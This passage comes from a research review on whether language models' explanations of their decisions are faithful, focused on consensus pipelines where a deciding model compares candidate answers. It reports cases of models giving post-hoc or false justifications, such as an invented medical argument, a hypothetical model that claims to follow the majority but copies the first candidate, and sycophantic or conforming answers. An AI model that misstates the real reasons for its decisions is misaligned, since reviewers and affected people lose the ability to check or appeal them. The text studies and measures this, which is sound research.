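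Many of the answers that didn't mention the hint were just a letter. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned a hint in 93% of its working texts but in none of its 819 visible answers. An answer of "B" gives no reasons, so it can't give false ones, as an explanation comparing several models could. The closest parallel to such an explanation in Young's data is a medical question on which DeepSeek-R1 noted in its working text that high blood sugar supported one option, then chose the hinted option. Its visible answer defended that choice with an argument about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the working text. A reader who saw only the answer would have taken that argument for the reason.

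Passing a cue test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because researchers can detect only the influences they thought to plant. Copier, the hypothetical deciding model that always repeats candidate 1, would make the same choice whatever date, name or expert label was added. Its shift rate would be zero and it would have no cue influence to acknowledge, but its claim to have followed the majority would still be false.

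## Experiments on when the answer is settled and what the model still represents

The experiments so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Other researchers have studied when the answer becomes fixed and what a model's internal state still contains after the model has agreed with others. If a deciding model's answer is fixed before it writes its comparison, the comparison is post-hoc even if it appears before the answer in the text. Most of these experiments use debating agents, which each read the others' answers and revise their own. A deciding model also has to respond to other models' answers.

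### Forcing an answer before the reasoning

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, had three copies of a model answer a question separately and then debate it for three rounds. In each round, each agent received the question, its own last response and the other two agents' responses. It then wrote out its reasoning and gave an answer. In a control condition called reflection, the agents went through the same rounds without seeing one another's responses. The researchers tested three open models of 8 to 10 billion parameters on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety.

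They then collected the responses in which an agent had changed its answer. For each one, they gave the model the same prompt without anything the agent had written and added the opening of the final-answer line. They recorded which option the model rated most likely. This forced answer is what the model would choose before writing any reasoning. The table shows how often it matched the agent's new answer.

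| Model | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In the debates, about half to two thirds of the changed answers were recoverable before the agent had written any argument for them. Batra and colleagues conclude that in many turns the written reasoning elaborates a choice the agent has already made. In the remaining cases, the forced answer was different from the final one, so the reasoning may well have influenced the change.

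The reflection figures are harder to interpret. When agents kept their answer, the forced answer matched it 97% to 99% of the time, so the model seems to repeat its earlier answer by default. The test counts only changed answers, so every such repetition is a miss. The agent's old answer is the only one in the prompt during reflection, but in debate the prompt often also includes the new answer in a peer's response, so the model can give it immediately.

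Batra and colleagues ran two controls on Qwen. In the first, they repeated the sentence "Let me work through this carefully" to a matched length before the forced answer. The gap between debate and reflection remained, at 62.9% versus 15.6%, so the amount of text before the answer made little difference. In the second, they inserted the same model's reasoning for a different question in the same subject area. This nearly closed the gap, at 52.6% versus 48.0%.

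Most of that change came from reflection, which rose by 26 points while debate fell by 13. The borrowed reasoning was about another question, so it can't have given the agents reasons for their new answers. It may only have made the model less likely to repeat its old answer. If so, many of the changes in reflection were also available before the agent reasoned, and the original comparison exaggerates how different debate is. The 65.4% figure doesn't depend on that comparison.

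Counting only changed answers also leaves out agents that switched and then switched back. On public-policy questions and moral trade-offs, Qwen's forced answers changed 15 to 20 percentage points more often than its written ones. Some agents apparently would have switched if they had answered at once, but returned to their old answer after writing their reasoning.

### An early answer is not always a decision

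Forcing a model to answer can also produce a choice it would not otherwise have made. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested this with judges that compare two responses. In 924 comparisons, small Qwen judges would not have started with a verdict. When the researchers took a verdict from the first token anyway, it changed with the order of the responses in 89.7% of these comparisons, nearly always because the judge picked whichever came first. When the same judges could write before giving a verdict, it changed in 47.5%. An early forced answer from a deciding model might therefore reveal little more than which candidate came first. In up to 5.5% of cases, judges that did open with a verdict named one response and then reasoned their way to the other.

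Other studies use a probe, a small program that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) shows why a probe's early success at predicting the final answer doesn't always mean that the model has already decided. The researchers gave a model puzzles with several possible answers and examined its activations just before its reasoning first named a wrong one. In 96.6% of cases, one probe identified the option that the model was about to name. Another probe, trained to predict the final answer, was right only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

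A probe can therefore pick up the next word rather than a decision. But on exam questions, with a different model and type of probe, Han and colleagues could read the final answer much better than the next answer mentioned. They changed several things at once, so they can't tell what reversed the result. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe may be able to read an answer before it becomes the model's preferred one. The preferred answer changed substantially during the reasoning and usually became stably correct only near the end.

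Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, and in some cases it could do so before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activations in the direction the probe had identified, they reversed the model's choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model then often justified the new choice in its reasoning, giving a different cause from the one the researchers knew to be real because they had produced it.

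*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) predicts that such justifications will rely either on false premises that support the answer or on true premises from which the answer doesn't follow. The psychiatric explanation that Bandara and colleagues published resembles the second kind, though ordinary bad reasoning would resemble it too.

### What in the peers' messages moved the agents

Agents change some of their answers during a debate that they would have changed without it. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-4o agents answer exam questions, then had each agent answer again under several conditions when the agents disagreed. The agents changed 37% of their answers when they saw nothing from the others, and 47% when they saw the others' answers without any reasons. In more than half of the cases where an agent changed its answer after seeing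 the others' answers, it had also changed its answer when it saw nothing. An agent that says it revised its answer because the others disagreed could easily be describing a change it would have made anyway.

The peers did affect the agent's answers, however. Of the answers that stayed the same without information from peers, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer once the agent could see it.

Batra and colleagues measured this influence in more detail. For an agent whose old answer was X and whose peer favored Y, they calculated

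m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

from the probabilities that the model gave the two options when forced to answer. An increase of 0.69 in m doubles the odds of Y against X.

In Qwen, showing the agent only its peers' final answers raised m by 0.59, which multiplied the odds of Y by about 1.8. Showing only their reasoning raised m by 1.31, which multiplied the odds by about 3.7. The researchers had removed the final-answer line from the reasoning, but an argument for Y usually reveals that its author favors Y, so the experiment can't fully separate the influence of the reasons from that of the answer.

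The two effects added up to roughly the full message's effect of 1.95 in Qwen. Their sum was smaller than the full message's effect in Llama and larger in Gemma. An explanation that assigned a fixed share of the influence to the peers' reasons would therefore be misleading for some models.

Describing a peer as having a strong rather than a poor record on similar questions also raised m, by 0.56 in Qwen, 0.88 in Llama and 1.91 in Gemma. Calling the peer a professor rather than a member of the public changed m much less, by 0.08, 0.01 and 0.79 respectively. Yet a probe could distinguish professors from members of the public fairly well in Qwen's activations, so the activations contained this information even though it hardly affected Qwen's answer.

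Batra and colleagues relabeled a peer's response as the agent's own previous one without changing its text, and m shifted towards that response by 0.75 to 1.30 across all three models. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt shifted m by about 0.03 at most. A deciding model usually has no previous response of its own, so this effect matters mainly in systems where that model also produces one of the candidate outputs and can tell which one is its own.

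### What agreement is worth after a debate

When agents copy one another, three matching answers may contain only one independent judgment. Batra and colleagues estimated how many independent voters a group was worth from ρ, the correlation between its agents' successes and failures:

n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

The three agents count as three voters if ρ is 0 and as one if it is 1. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, a group counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. By then, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous.

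This agreement did little to improve accuracy. In Qwen and Gemma, the majority answer after three rounds of debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the agents' first answers. Llama showed no clear gain. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debate than after reflection. Groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), an earlier study with older models, found that debate lowered average accuracy on commonsense questions in every group tested.

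A developer who adds a round of debate to a consensus pipeline before the comparison therefore gives up much of the members' independence.

### A fact that the agent no longer states

An agent that joins the majority may have been persuaded, or it may only be repeating the majority's answer. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for the difference inside the model. They used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer Madrid, a model has to work out that the church is in Spain, but neither the question nor the answer mentions Spain.

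An agent first answered correctly alone. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. Ni and Zou checked whether the agent's activations still represented Spain when it began its second answer.

They used the Jacobian lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and only the last layer's activations translate directly into scores for the next word. The lens estimates which words an earlier layer's activations make more likely. Its developers ran a thousand texts through a model and measured how a small change at each layer would affect the last layer, both at the same point in the text and at later points. They averaged these effects into a matrix J for each layer. The scores for a layer's activations h are then

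scores = W · norm(J h)

where norm rescales the numbers and W is the model's own conversion from activations to words. The result is a ranked list of the words that these activations would, on average, lead the model to write now or later. The developers describe the lens as approximate, and its basic version covers only concepts that fit into a single token, which is a word or part of one.

Ni and Zou checked whether the unstated fact was among the top 100 of the model's 128,000 or more tokens. They then subtracted how often an unrelated fact of the same kind, such as another country, appeared there. A score of 0 means the original fact appeared no more often than the unrelated one, and a score near 1 means the original fact almost always appeared and the unrelated one almost never did. They chose the layers and hypotheses before running the tests.

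In the main runs, the agent could see its own first answer. In a follow-up, Ni and Zou either hid that answer or had the agent answer for the first time after seeing its peers' answers. The table shows how often agents gave the peers' wrong answer and, for those that did, the score for the original fact.

| Model | Gave in: answer visible | Gave in: answer hidden | Gave in: no earlier answer | Score: answer visible | Score: answer hidden | Score: no earlier answer |
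|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The condition with no earlier answer is the closest to a consensus pipeline, where the deciding model also reads the candidate outputs before answering. The models could answer all of these questions correctly on their own, but they repeated the peers' wrong answer 43% to 77% of the time. Even then, all four models represented the fact behind the right answer more often than the unrelated fact.

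### What the readout can't establish

Ni and Zou stress that a model can represent a fact without believing it. It might compute "Spain" from "Sagrada Familia" without using that fact to answer. To test whether the fact could still affect the answer, they took agents that had given in and pushed their activations towards the fact. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for a push towards an unrelated fact. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%, a much less certain difference. The push had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou picked the most effective strength of push after seeing the results, so these numbers are probably somewhat too high.

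A low score doesn't show that the agent was persuaded. In one control, a coordinator ordered the agents to report the wrong answer regardless of what they believed. The score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models, although the agents had received no argument. Llama's 0.03 in the main runs could therefore mean that its agents were persuaded, or that they didn't compute the fact when they could copy an answer.

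The scores also depend on the cutoff. When Ni and Zou counted only the top 10 tokens, the main score fell to 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and to zero in the other three models. In an earlier attempt to read the agent's preferred multiple-choice letter, the readout never ranked that letter first in 1,000 cases where an agent was following instructions to report a different one.

Reading the activations didn't lead to better group decisions either. When copies of each model debated freely, Ni and Zou took a vote based on the answers that ranked highest in the activations. In the first round, this vote was less accurate for all four models than a vote on the stated answers. Only Llama had enough agents give in during free debate for the main test to be repeated. Those 29 agents still represented the original fact, with a score of 0.20.

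A transcript can therefore show agreement that the model's internal state doesn't fully match. Whether a comparison explanation is faithful in such a case depends on the reason it gives. Suppose three candidates and the deciding model all answer "Rome". If the model writes that it followed the unanimous candidates, its explanation could be entirely faithful, even if it still represents Spain. If it writes that it checked their answer and found it correct, the claim would be doubtful, especially if a push towards Spain brought back "Madrid". Ni and Zou's agents only completed a sentence and gave no reasons, so the experiment didn't test claims like these.

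### Agreement and reasoning that hide conflicts

Agents can also agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) illustrates this with three agents that all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but each give a mutually exclusive explanation of how the drug works. Wang and Yang had groups of three agents answer medical questions and used software to match each step in one agent's reasoning with the closest step from another agent that gave the same answer. When the agents had answered separately, the software marked 10% to 16% of the matched steps as contradictions.

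The member models in a consensus pipeline also answer separately, so a deciding model that writes "all three models agree" may be leaving out conflicts of this kind. If the member models return only a label, as in the psychiatric workflow, a reviewer cannot find these conflicts.

After one round of debate on the more open-ended set of questions, marked contradictions fell from 14% to 5%, but the agents' reasoning became slightly less similar. Wang and Yang call this apparent increase in agreement the consistency illusion. The evidence for this effect is mixed. The overall change was negligible on the other set, and about one question in seven dropped out because the debate left no majority. Under the most pessimistic assumption about those questions, contradictions would have increased. The software's alignment scores also correlated only weakly (0.26) with ratings by medically trained annotators.

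Wang and Yang then had the agents name a medical fact behind every claim and state whether they agreed with specific claims by the others. This made their reasoning much more similar without making their answers more accurate. It also exposed some conflicts that might have gone unnoticed in vaguer reasoning. Among the 50 cases in each set where the agents were right but their reasoning was least similar, the number with contradictory premises rose from 2 to 12 in one set and from 1 to 15 in the other.

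Written reasoning can also hide why a single model gave in to someone else's view. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to adopt the view of a user or an authority in the prompt. Asking for reasoning usually reduced it. When the prompt said a Stanford professor favored a wrong option, Qwen-2.5-7B abandoned a correct answer for it 84% of the time without reasoning and 21% with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning raised the rate from 16% to 25%.

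When a model gave in on a question with a right answer, its reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, and then abruptly ended with the suggested one. A careful reader can catch this mismatch. On questions with no right answer, the reasoning mostly gave the advantages of the suggested option and ignored its drawbacks. This is much harder to spot, because a one-sided argument can be coherent. When reasoning led a model away from the suggestion, the text usually didn't mention the suggestion.

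These results also suggest that a model doesn't always settle on its answer before it starts writing. Feng and colleagues measured how strongly three open models preferred the suggested answer at intervals during their reasoning, and the preference often grew or shrank. They had grouped the cases by whether the answers with and without reasoning differed, so some movement was bound to appear. The request for reasoning also weakened the preference before the models had written anything, so the written text doesn't account for the whole improvement. Still, a deciding model's comparison could in some cases help produce its decision.

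### From debating agents to a deciding model

The percentages that Batra and colleagues found may not apply to a deciding model. Their agents were revising their own answers and tended to repeat them, while a deciding model usually starts without an answer of its own. It might adopt a candidate's answer more readily, as Qwen3.5-4B did when Ni and Zou removed its earlier answer, or it might settle on one only after comparing the candidates. Many deciding models are also much more capable than the small open models in these experiments.

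Judges are a closer match because they compare answers without having given one themselves. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that, across 41 judges, the median point at which editing the activations could first reverse a verdict was 58% of the way through the layers. The verdict became readable only in later layers, so a judge may already have decided even when a probe finds no verdict.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used activations from four judge models, recorded before each verdict, to predict which verdicts would change if the answers swapped places. The study doesn't establish that the judges used this information. But if the method also works for models that choose among candidates, it could identify decisions that depend on the candidates' order, even when the written comparison doesn't mention order.

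Looking at the model's probabilities at the point where it states its verdict may not be enough. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that a judge that reasons first has already written its choice into the text by then, so the verdict only copies it. To find out when a deciding model settles on its answer, researchers would have to make it answer before the comparison and at several points during it. They would also need to shuffle the candidates to rule out the preference for the first position that Villuri and colleagues found.

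Developers who rent a deciding model from another company usually can't read its activations, and they may not be able to interrupt it and force an answer. They can still change its inputs and check whether its explanations predict what it does next.

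## Tests of whether an explanation predicts what the system will do

If an explanation gives the real reasons for a decision, reading it should help someone predict what the system will do in similar cases. Such tests have produced the most favourable evidence so far for models' explanations of themselves.

### The test and its results

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it reads a short description of a patient and predicts whether the patient has heart disease. Another model, the predictor, then guesses what the first model will say about a similar patient. The predictor guesses once with only the original question and answer, and once with the explanation as well.

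The researchers drew 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results over five predictors. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

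normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Claude Opus 4.5, the predictors were right 74.0% of the time without explanations and 81.4% with them. That is an improvement of 7.4 points out of a possible 26, a normalised gain of 28%.

Explanations from all 18 models helped predict what the models would do. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The smallest Qwen model had the lowest score, but larger commercial models did not consistently score higher than smaller ones.

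No explanation could have earned a perfect score, because the models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. A predictor that always gave Qwen3-32B's most common answer would have reached a normalised gain of 78%, compared with 36% for the model's own explanations. This uncertainty never appeared in the explanations.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The normalised gain was 43% on the diabetes questions but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where the explanations of all the Gemma models made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, explaining that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures" because the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, although the same principle would have meant continuing straight.

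The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in 6% to 15% of cases for the ten models they list. The count can include cases where the predictors were already wrong before reading the explanation, so the explanation didn't necessarily mislead them.

### A comparison explanation under the same test

In the earlier loan example, A and B advised refusal and C advised granting the loan. The deciding model wrote that it followed the majority, but it always repeated the first candidate. Its explanation predicts what the model will do if the candidates change, and the table compares those predictions with what it would actually do.

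| Change to the candidates | Decision the explanation predicts | Decision if the model repeats the first candidate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both advise granting | Grant | Grant |
| Only A switches to granting | Grant | Grant |
| Only B switches to granting | Grant | Refuse |
| C switches to refusing | Refuse | Refuse |
| C moves to the top of the list | Refuse | Grant |

The false explanation passes the most obvious test, which is to change both members of the majority. It fails only when B changes alone or the order changes.

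A false explanation can score fairly well. For example, an observer without the explanation might expect a refusal in all five cases. If the model actually repeats the first candidate, this observer is right in two cases without the explanation and three with it. The normalised gain is 33%, close to the best results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, although the stated reason had nothing to do with the decision.

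A true explanation can also produce no gain, because the gain measures how much the explanation adds to what a particular observer already assumes. If the deciding model does follow the majority, the same observer improves from two correct predictions to all five, a normalised gain of 100%. But an observer who had already guessed the majority rule from the record would get all five right without the explanation, so the explanation could not improve that observer's score.

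### What the predictor learns

An explanation may help the predictor because it contains useful information about the task, whichever model wrote it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The test used the top three models in each family.

| Family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
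|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, and the researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitute explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of it didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation. The remaining advantage could also arise without a model observing its own reasoning. For example, a model that gives a lot of weight to age when it diagnoses patients may also tend to mention age in its explanations.

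Some of the shared gain probably comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict changes that don't happen. In cases where the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern with questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning raised a predictor's accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama 3's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on other models' answers. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and the predictor correctly concluded that a question about the Eastern office had no answer. This information was about the passage, and any careful reader could have supplied it.

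Explanations that the models wrote after answering added only 3 to 4 points in that study, but other results don't support showing users the reasoning instead. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the Qwen models' short explanations were more useful than their reasoning, which was over five times as long. Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), an earlier experiment with general-knowledge questions, found hardly any difference between the two. It also found that explanations helped human readers, and that a weaker predictor model gained about twice as much from them as a stronger one.

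A predictor may also ignore the explanation and solve the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of small text classifiers on test sets where the classifier was wrong half the time. On several datasets, predictors that knew only the task and the category names were right more than 70% of the time, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. A small gain in accuracy can therefore mean that the explanation was uninformative or that the predictor made little use of it.

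With the category names hidden behind labels such as "Class_1", the best-scoring explanation was a dummy that revealed which category each label stood for but contained no information about how the classifier worked.

### Unusual behaviour is harder to explain

The classification tasks in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* have a fixed list of features and two possible answers. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviour in response to ordinary user requests. An investigating model looked for odd behaviour in a model's responses, edited the prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour recurred.

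For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short programming function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which didn't describe what they did. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked two Qwen models to explain behaviours of this kind, and tested whether the explanations helped five other models predict the effects of the edits. The five models predicted no better with the explanations than with the original conversation alone. In tests on Qwen and Gemma models, three tools for reading a model's activations didn't help predictors either.

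Karvonen and colleagues suggest that differences in the tasks may explain why their results differ from those of the more favourable study. If so, the favourable results apply best to pipelines that choose from a few labels based on a structured record, such as a loan application. They are a weaker guide to podcast scripts, and perhaps also to surprising decisions, which people are especially likely to question.

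### Prediction, consistency and cause

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that all tests that edit an input and compare the outputs measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's explanations and answers fit together. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it, because the model could produce its answers and its explanations by different internal processes. When they ran several existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the tests gave widely different results.

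"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" proposes CC-SHAP, a measure that uses Shapley values to estimate how much each part of the input contributes to the model's answer and how much it contributes to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. The paper describes this as coming closer to the model's internals, but still as a measure of self-consistency.

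Testing a model's decisions cannot confirm its claims about its internal process. Suppose the deciding model writes that it checked model B's reasoning against the applicant's payslip. A model that only counted votes could make the same decisions in every case a tester tried. But "I refused because A and B advised it" is also a claim about the inputs, and a tester can check directly whether A's and B's advice made a difference by changing it. This claim may matter more to someone who wants to appeal a decision.

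Even for claims about inputs, the test works only if it includes cases where the stated reason and the real one predict different decisions. If a pipeline always lists its strongest member first, a deciding model that favours the first position could write that it trusts the strongest member, and this explanation would correctly predict its decision in every ordinary case.

Herrewijnen and colleagues go further, arguing that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for models' self-explanations. They cite the problems described earlier (random variation, unnatural edits and answers from memory) and note that even a trivial edit, such as removing a comma, can change an answer. They don't discuss prediction tests in detail, but all of these problems could affect those tests too.

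*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* addresses several of these points. The researchers estimated how much random variation limited the scores of two models, and used real records instead of damaged text. Rewording the prompt in three ways left Qwen3-32B's normalised gain between 26% and 30%, although this doesn't rule out sensitivity to smaller changes in individual cases. If a model ignores the input that its explanation cites, the test has found a fault in the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge.

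Their own recommendation also depends on some test of faithfulness. They want researchers to judge explanations by whether people can act on them, but they consider it unsafe to act on an unfaithful explanation. Someone therefore has to identify the unfaithful ones, and imperfect tests with known error rates are more useful for this than no tests.

### Training models to give faithful explanations

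If researchers can score explanations, they can also train a model to write ones that score higher. Cheah and colleagues inserted a word or a hint into a prompt and recorded whether it changed the model's decision. They then showed the model its decision and had it write an explanation. They rewarded it for mentioning an insertion that had changed the decision, or for leaving out one that had not. Half of the insertions in the training data had changed the decision, so always or never mentioning the insertion would have earned the reward only half the time.

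The measure of success was the correlation between an inserted word or hint's influence on the model and its mention in the explanation, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. For inserted words, training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.54 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 in Qwen3 8B. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the reported correlations are 0.664 and 0.607, respectively.

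The scores for hints need checking because the paper gives the same two figures for a different experiment, in which the models learned to answer yes or no to whether an insertion had affected them. The best score on new datasets, 0.691, is also the same in both experiments. These matches could be coincidences, but a copying error seems more likely.

Cheah and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to two datasets not used in training, but much less well to a different kind of influence. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training on inserted words, but training on hints didn't help it with inserted words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer. A deciding model that had learned to disclose an expert's hint might therefore still not disclose that it favours the first candidate.

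The reward is also flawed because Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions mattered before training and never updated these records, although training can change a model's decisions. They acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from decisions that shifted towards the old records. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which are less likely to mention something irrelevant but give a reader less to check.

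Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used the prediction test as a training reward, giving models a higher reward when their reasoning helped another model predict their answers. With planted hints, training raised the monitoring score by 35 points. This score combines how often the monitor detected a hint's influence with how often it correctly found none. With more general follow-up questions, prediction accuracy rose by only 2 points. Hase and Potts chose questions on which the predictor and the model disagreed about the right answer, so the predictor couldn't succeed just by solving the task. The improvement from training on hints that argued for an answer also didn't extend to hints that argued against one.

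Teaching a model to answer a specific question about its behaviour may be easier than teaching it to explain that behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-8B to predict whether particular edits would change its behaviour. They tested it on moral questions in which the user had stated an opinion, and asked whether its verdict would have been different without that opinion. It predicted a different verdict in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in 9% of the cases where it hadn't. Another version, trained to write full explanations, attributed its verdict to the opinion in 84% and 82% of these cases respectively, so its explanations were almost useless for telling the two groups apart.

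The successful training doesn't seem to have given the model special access to its own workings. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama on the same data about Qwen's behaviour, Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and the same was true with the roles reversed.

### Passing an explanation to another model

In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) replaced models' own reasoning with reasoning written by another model. They first had a separate model remove any statement of the final answer. On medical calculations, sharing the reasoning raised agreement among five models from 25% to as much as 66%. On a task where the models had to infer an instruction from examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62%.

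Some of the additional agreement was on wrong answers. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss got 45% of the medical calculations right with no written reasoning, but only 24% when given reasoning from a much smaller model. The members' reasons can therefore make a consensus pipeline less accurate if the deciding model adopts them too readily.

These results show that other models can use the reasoning, which Pal and colleagues note is different from the reasoning being faithful. The text may lead a receiving model to an answer that the writing model reached for other reasons, so their agreement doesn't show how the writing model decided. For example, a model might refuse a loan because refusal came first in its list, then write a persuasive argument about the applicant's low income. Other models may well read that argument and refuse the loan too.

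Pal and colleagues had several models propose each next sentence of an explanation and another model pick the one it rated least surprising. The resulting text wasn't any single model's account of its decision, yet it often produced more agreement among models than reasoning from one model did. In a small study, 15 researchers tended to prefer explanations that produced more agreement, so agreement may be a better measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

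Selecting explanations that transfer well to other models could favour unfaithful ones, because the real cause of a decision may be a quirk of the model that made it. For example, if a model truthfully explained that it refused a loan because refusal was the first option listed, that explanation would lead few other models to refuse.

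## How to test a whole pipeline

Researchers usually test explanations of a whole agent by comparing them with the agent's log. The log doesn't record what caused the decision, so these tests measure how well an explanation matches the log, not whether it identifies the cause.

### Current tests of agents' explanations

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage method for turning an agent's logs into explanations. A language model and a set of fixed rules first build a structured report. It breaks the user's request into requirements and records, step by step, whether the agent acted as if each one was settled and what evidence the log contained. Every positive entry must point to a place in the log. A model then writes a readable summary of the report. An annotator built reports by hand for 32 logs, and the automatic reports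 reproduced 82% of the annotator's entries on average, counting any discrepancy as an error. When a model wrote the whole report in one go, it reproduced 6%.

This measures how closely the explanation matches the log. It can expose an agent that quoted a price without looking it up. In the loan example, however, it would probably show the refusal as well supported, even though the deciding model only repeats the first candidate.

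Chaduvula and colleagues compared log-based explanations with feature-based ones, which score how much each part of an input contributes to an output. Feature scores were fairly stable for a simple program that sorts job adverts, but they couldn't show where a particular agent run had gone wrong. For that, GPT-5 read the agents' logs and marked violations of six rules, such as keeping track of the state of the task. In 50 airline customer-service tasks, it marked this violation in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. (Those percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, but the paper elsewhere lists 22 and 28.)

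This evidence also comes from the log, and the experiment doesn't test causes. GPT-5 marked incorrect use of tools more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), though the mistakes presumably didn't help those runs succeed. Chaduvula and colleagues call their conclusions mainly correlational.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests whether the causes named in an explanation affected the decision. The system explains the moves of neural networks that play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. A language model drafts an explanation, splits it into claims and tests the doubtful ones before the user sees anything. If the draft says the network made a move to get iron, for example, the system can remove the iron from the game state and run the network again. If the move stays the same, the system deletes or rewrites the claim.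 It leaves out claims it can't settle or marks them as uncertain.

To score each explanation, an evaluator model read it and made five predictions about what the network would do in edited game states. Software then ran the network to check them. With claim testing, 46% of the predictions were right, compared with 20% for the best alternative and 18% when the model reflected on its draft without running any tests. When Kim and colleagues started both methods from identical drafts, testing beat reflection by 22 points (95% confidence interval 16 to 28).

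The advantage may come partly from the scoring, because an explanation that lists the edits already tried gives the evaluator ready-made predictions. Kim and colleagues discounted copied edits in a separate experiment with tabular data, but the scoring rule they describe for the game has no such discount. They also note that they didn't give the untested version the same number of extra queries to the network.

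The approach still suits a consensus pipeline well. The tester edits the candidate outputs instead of a game state, then reruns the deciding model.

### Splitting the explanation into claims

The tester first breaks the comparison explanation into claims and, before running any tests, writes down what result would refute each one. The loan explanation might contain the following claims.

| Claim | Check | Result that counts against it |
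|---|---|---|
| A and B advise refusing the loan | Read their stored outputs | Either one advises something else |
| I follow the majority | Replace B's output with advice to grant | The model still refuses |
| The order of the answers played no part | List C first | The model grants the loan |
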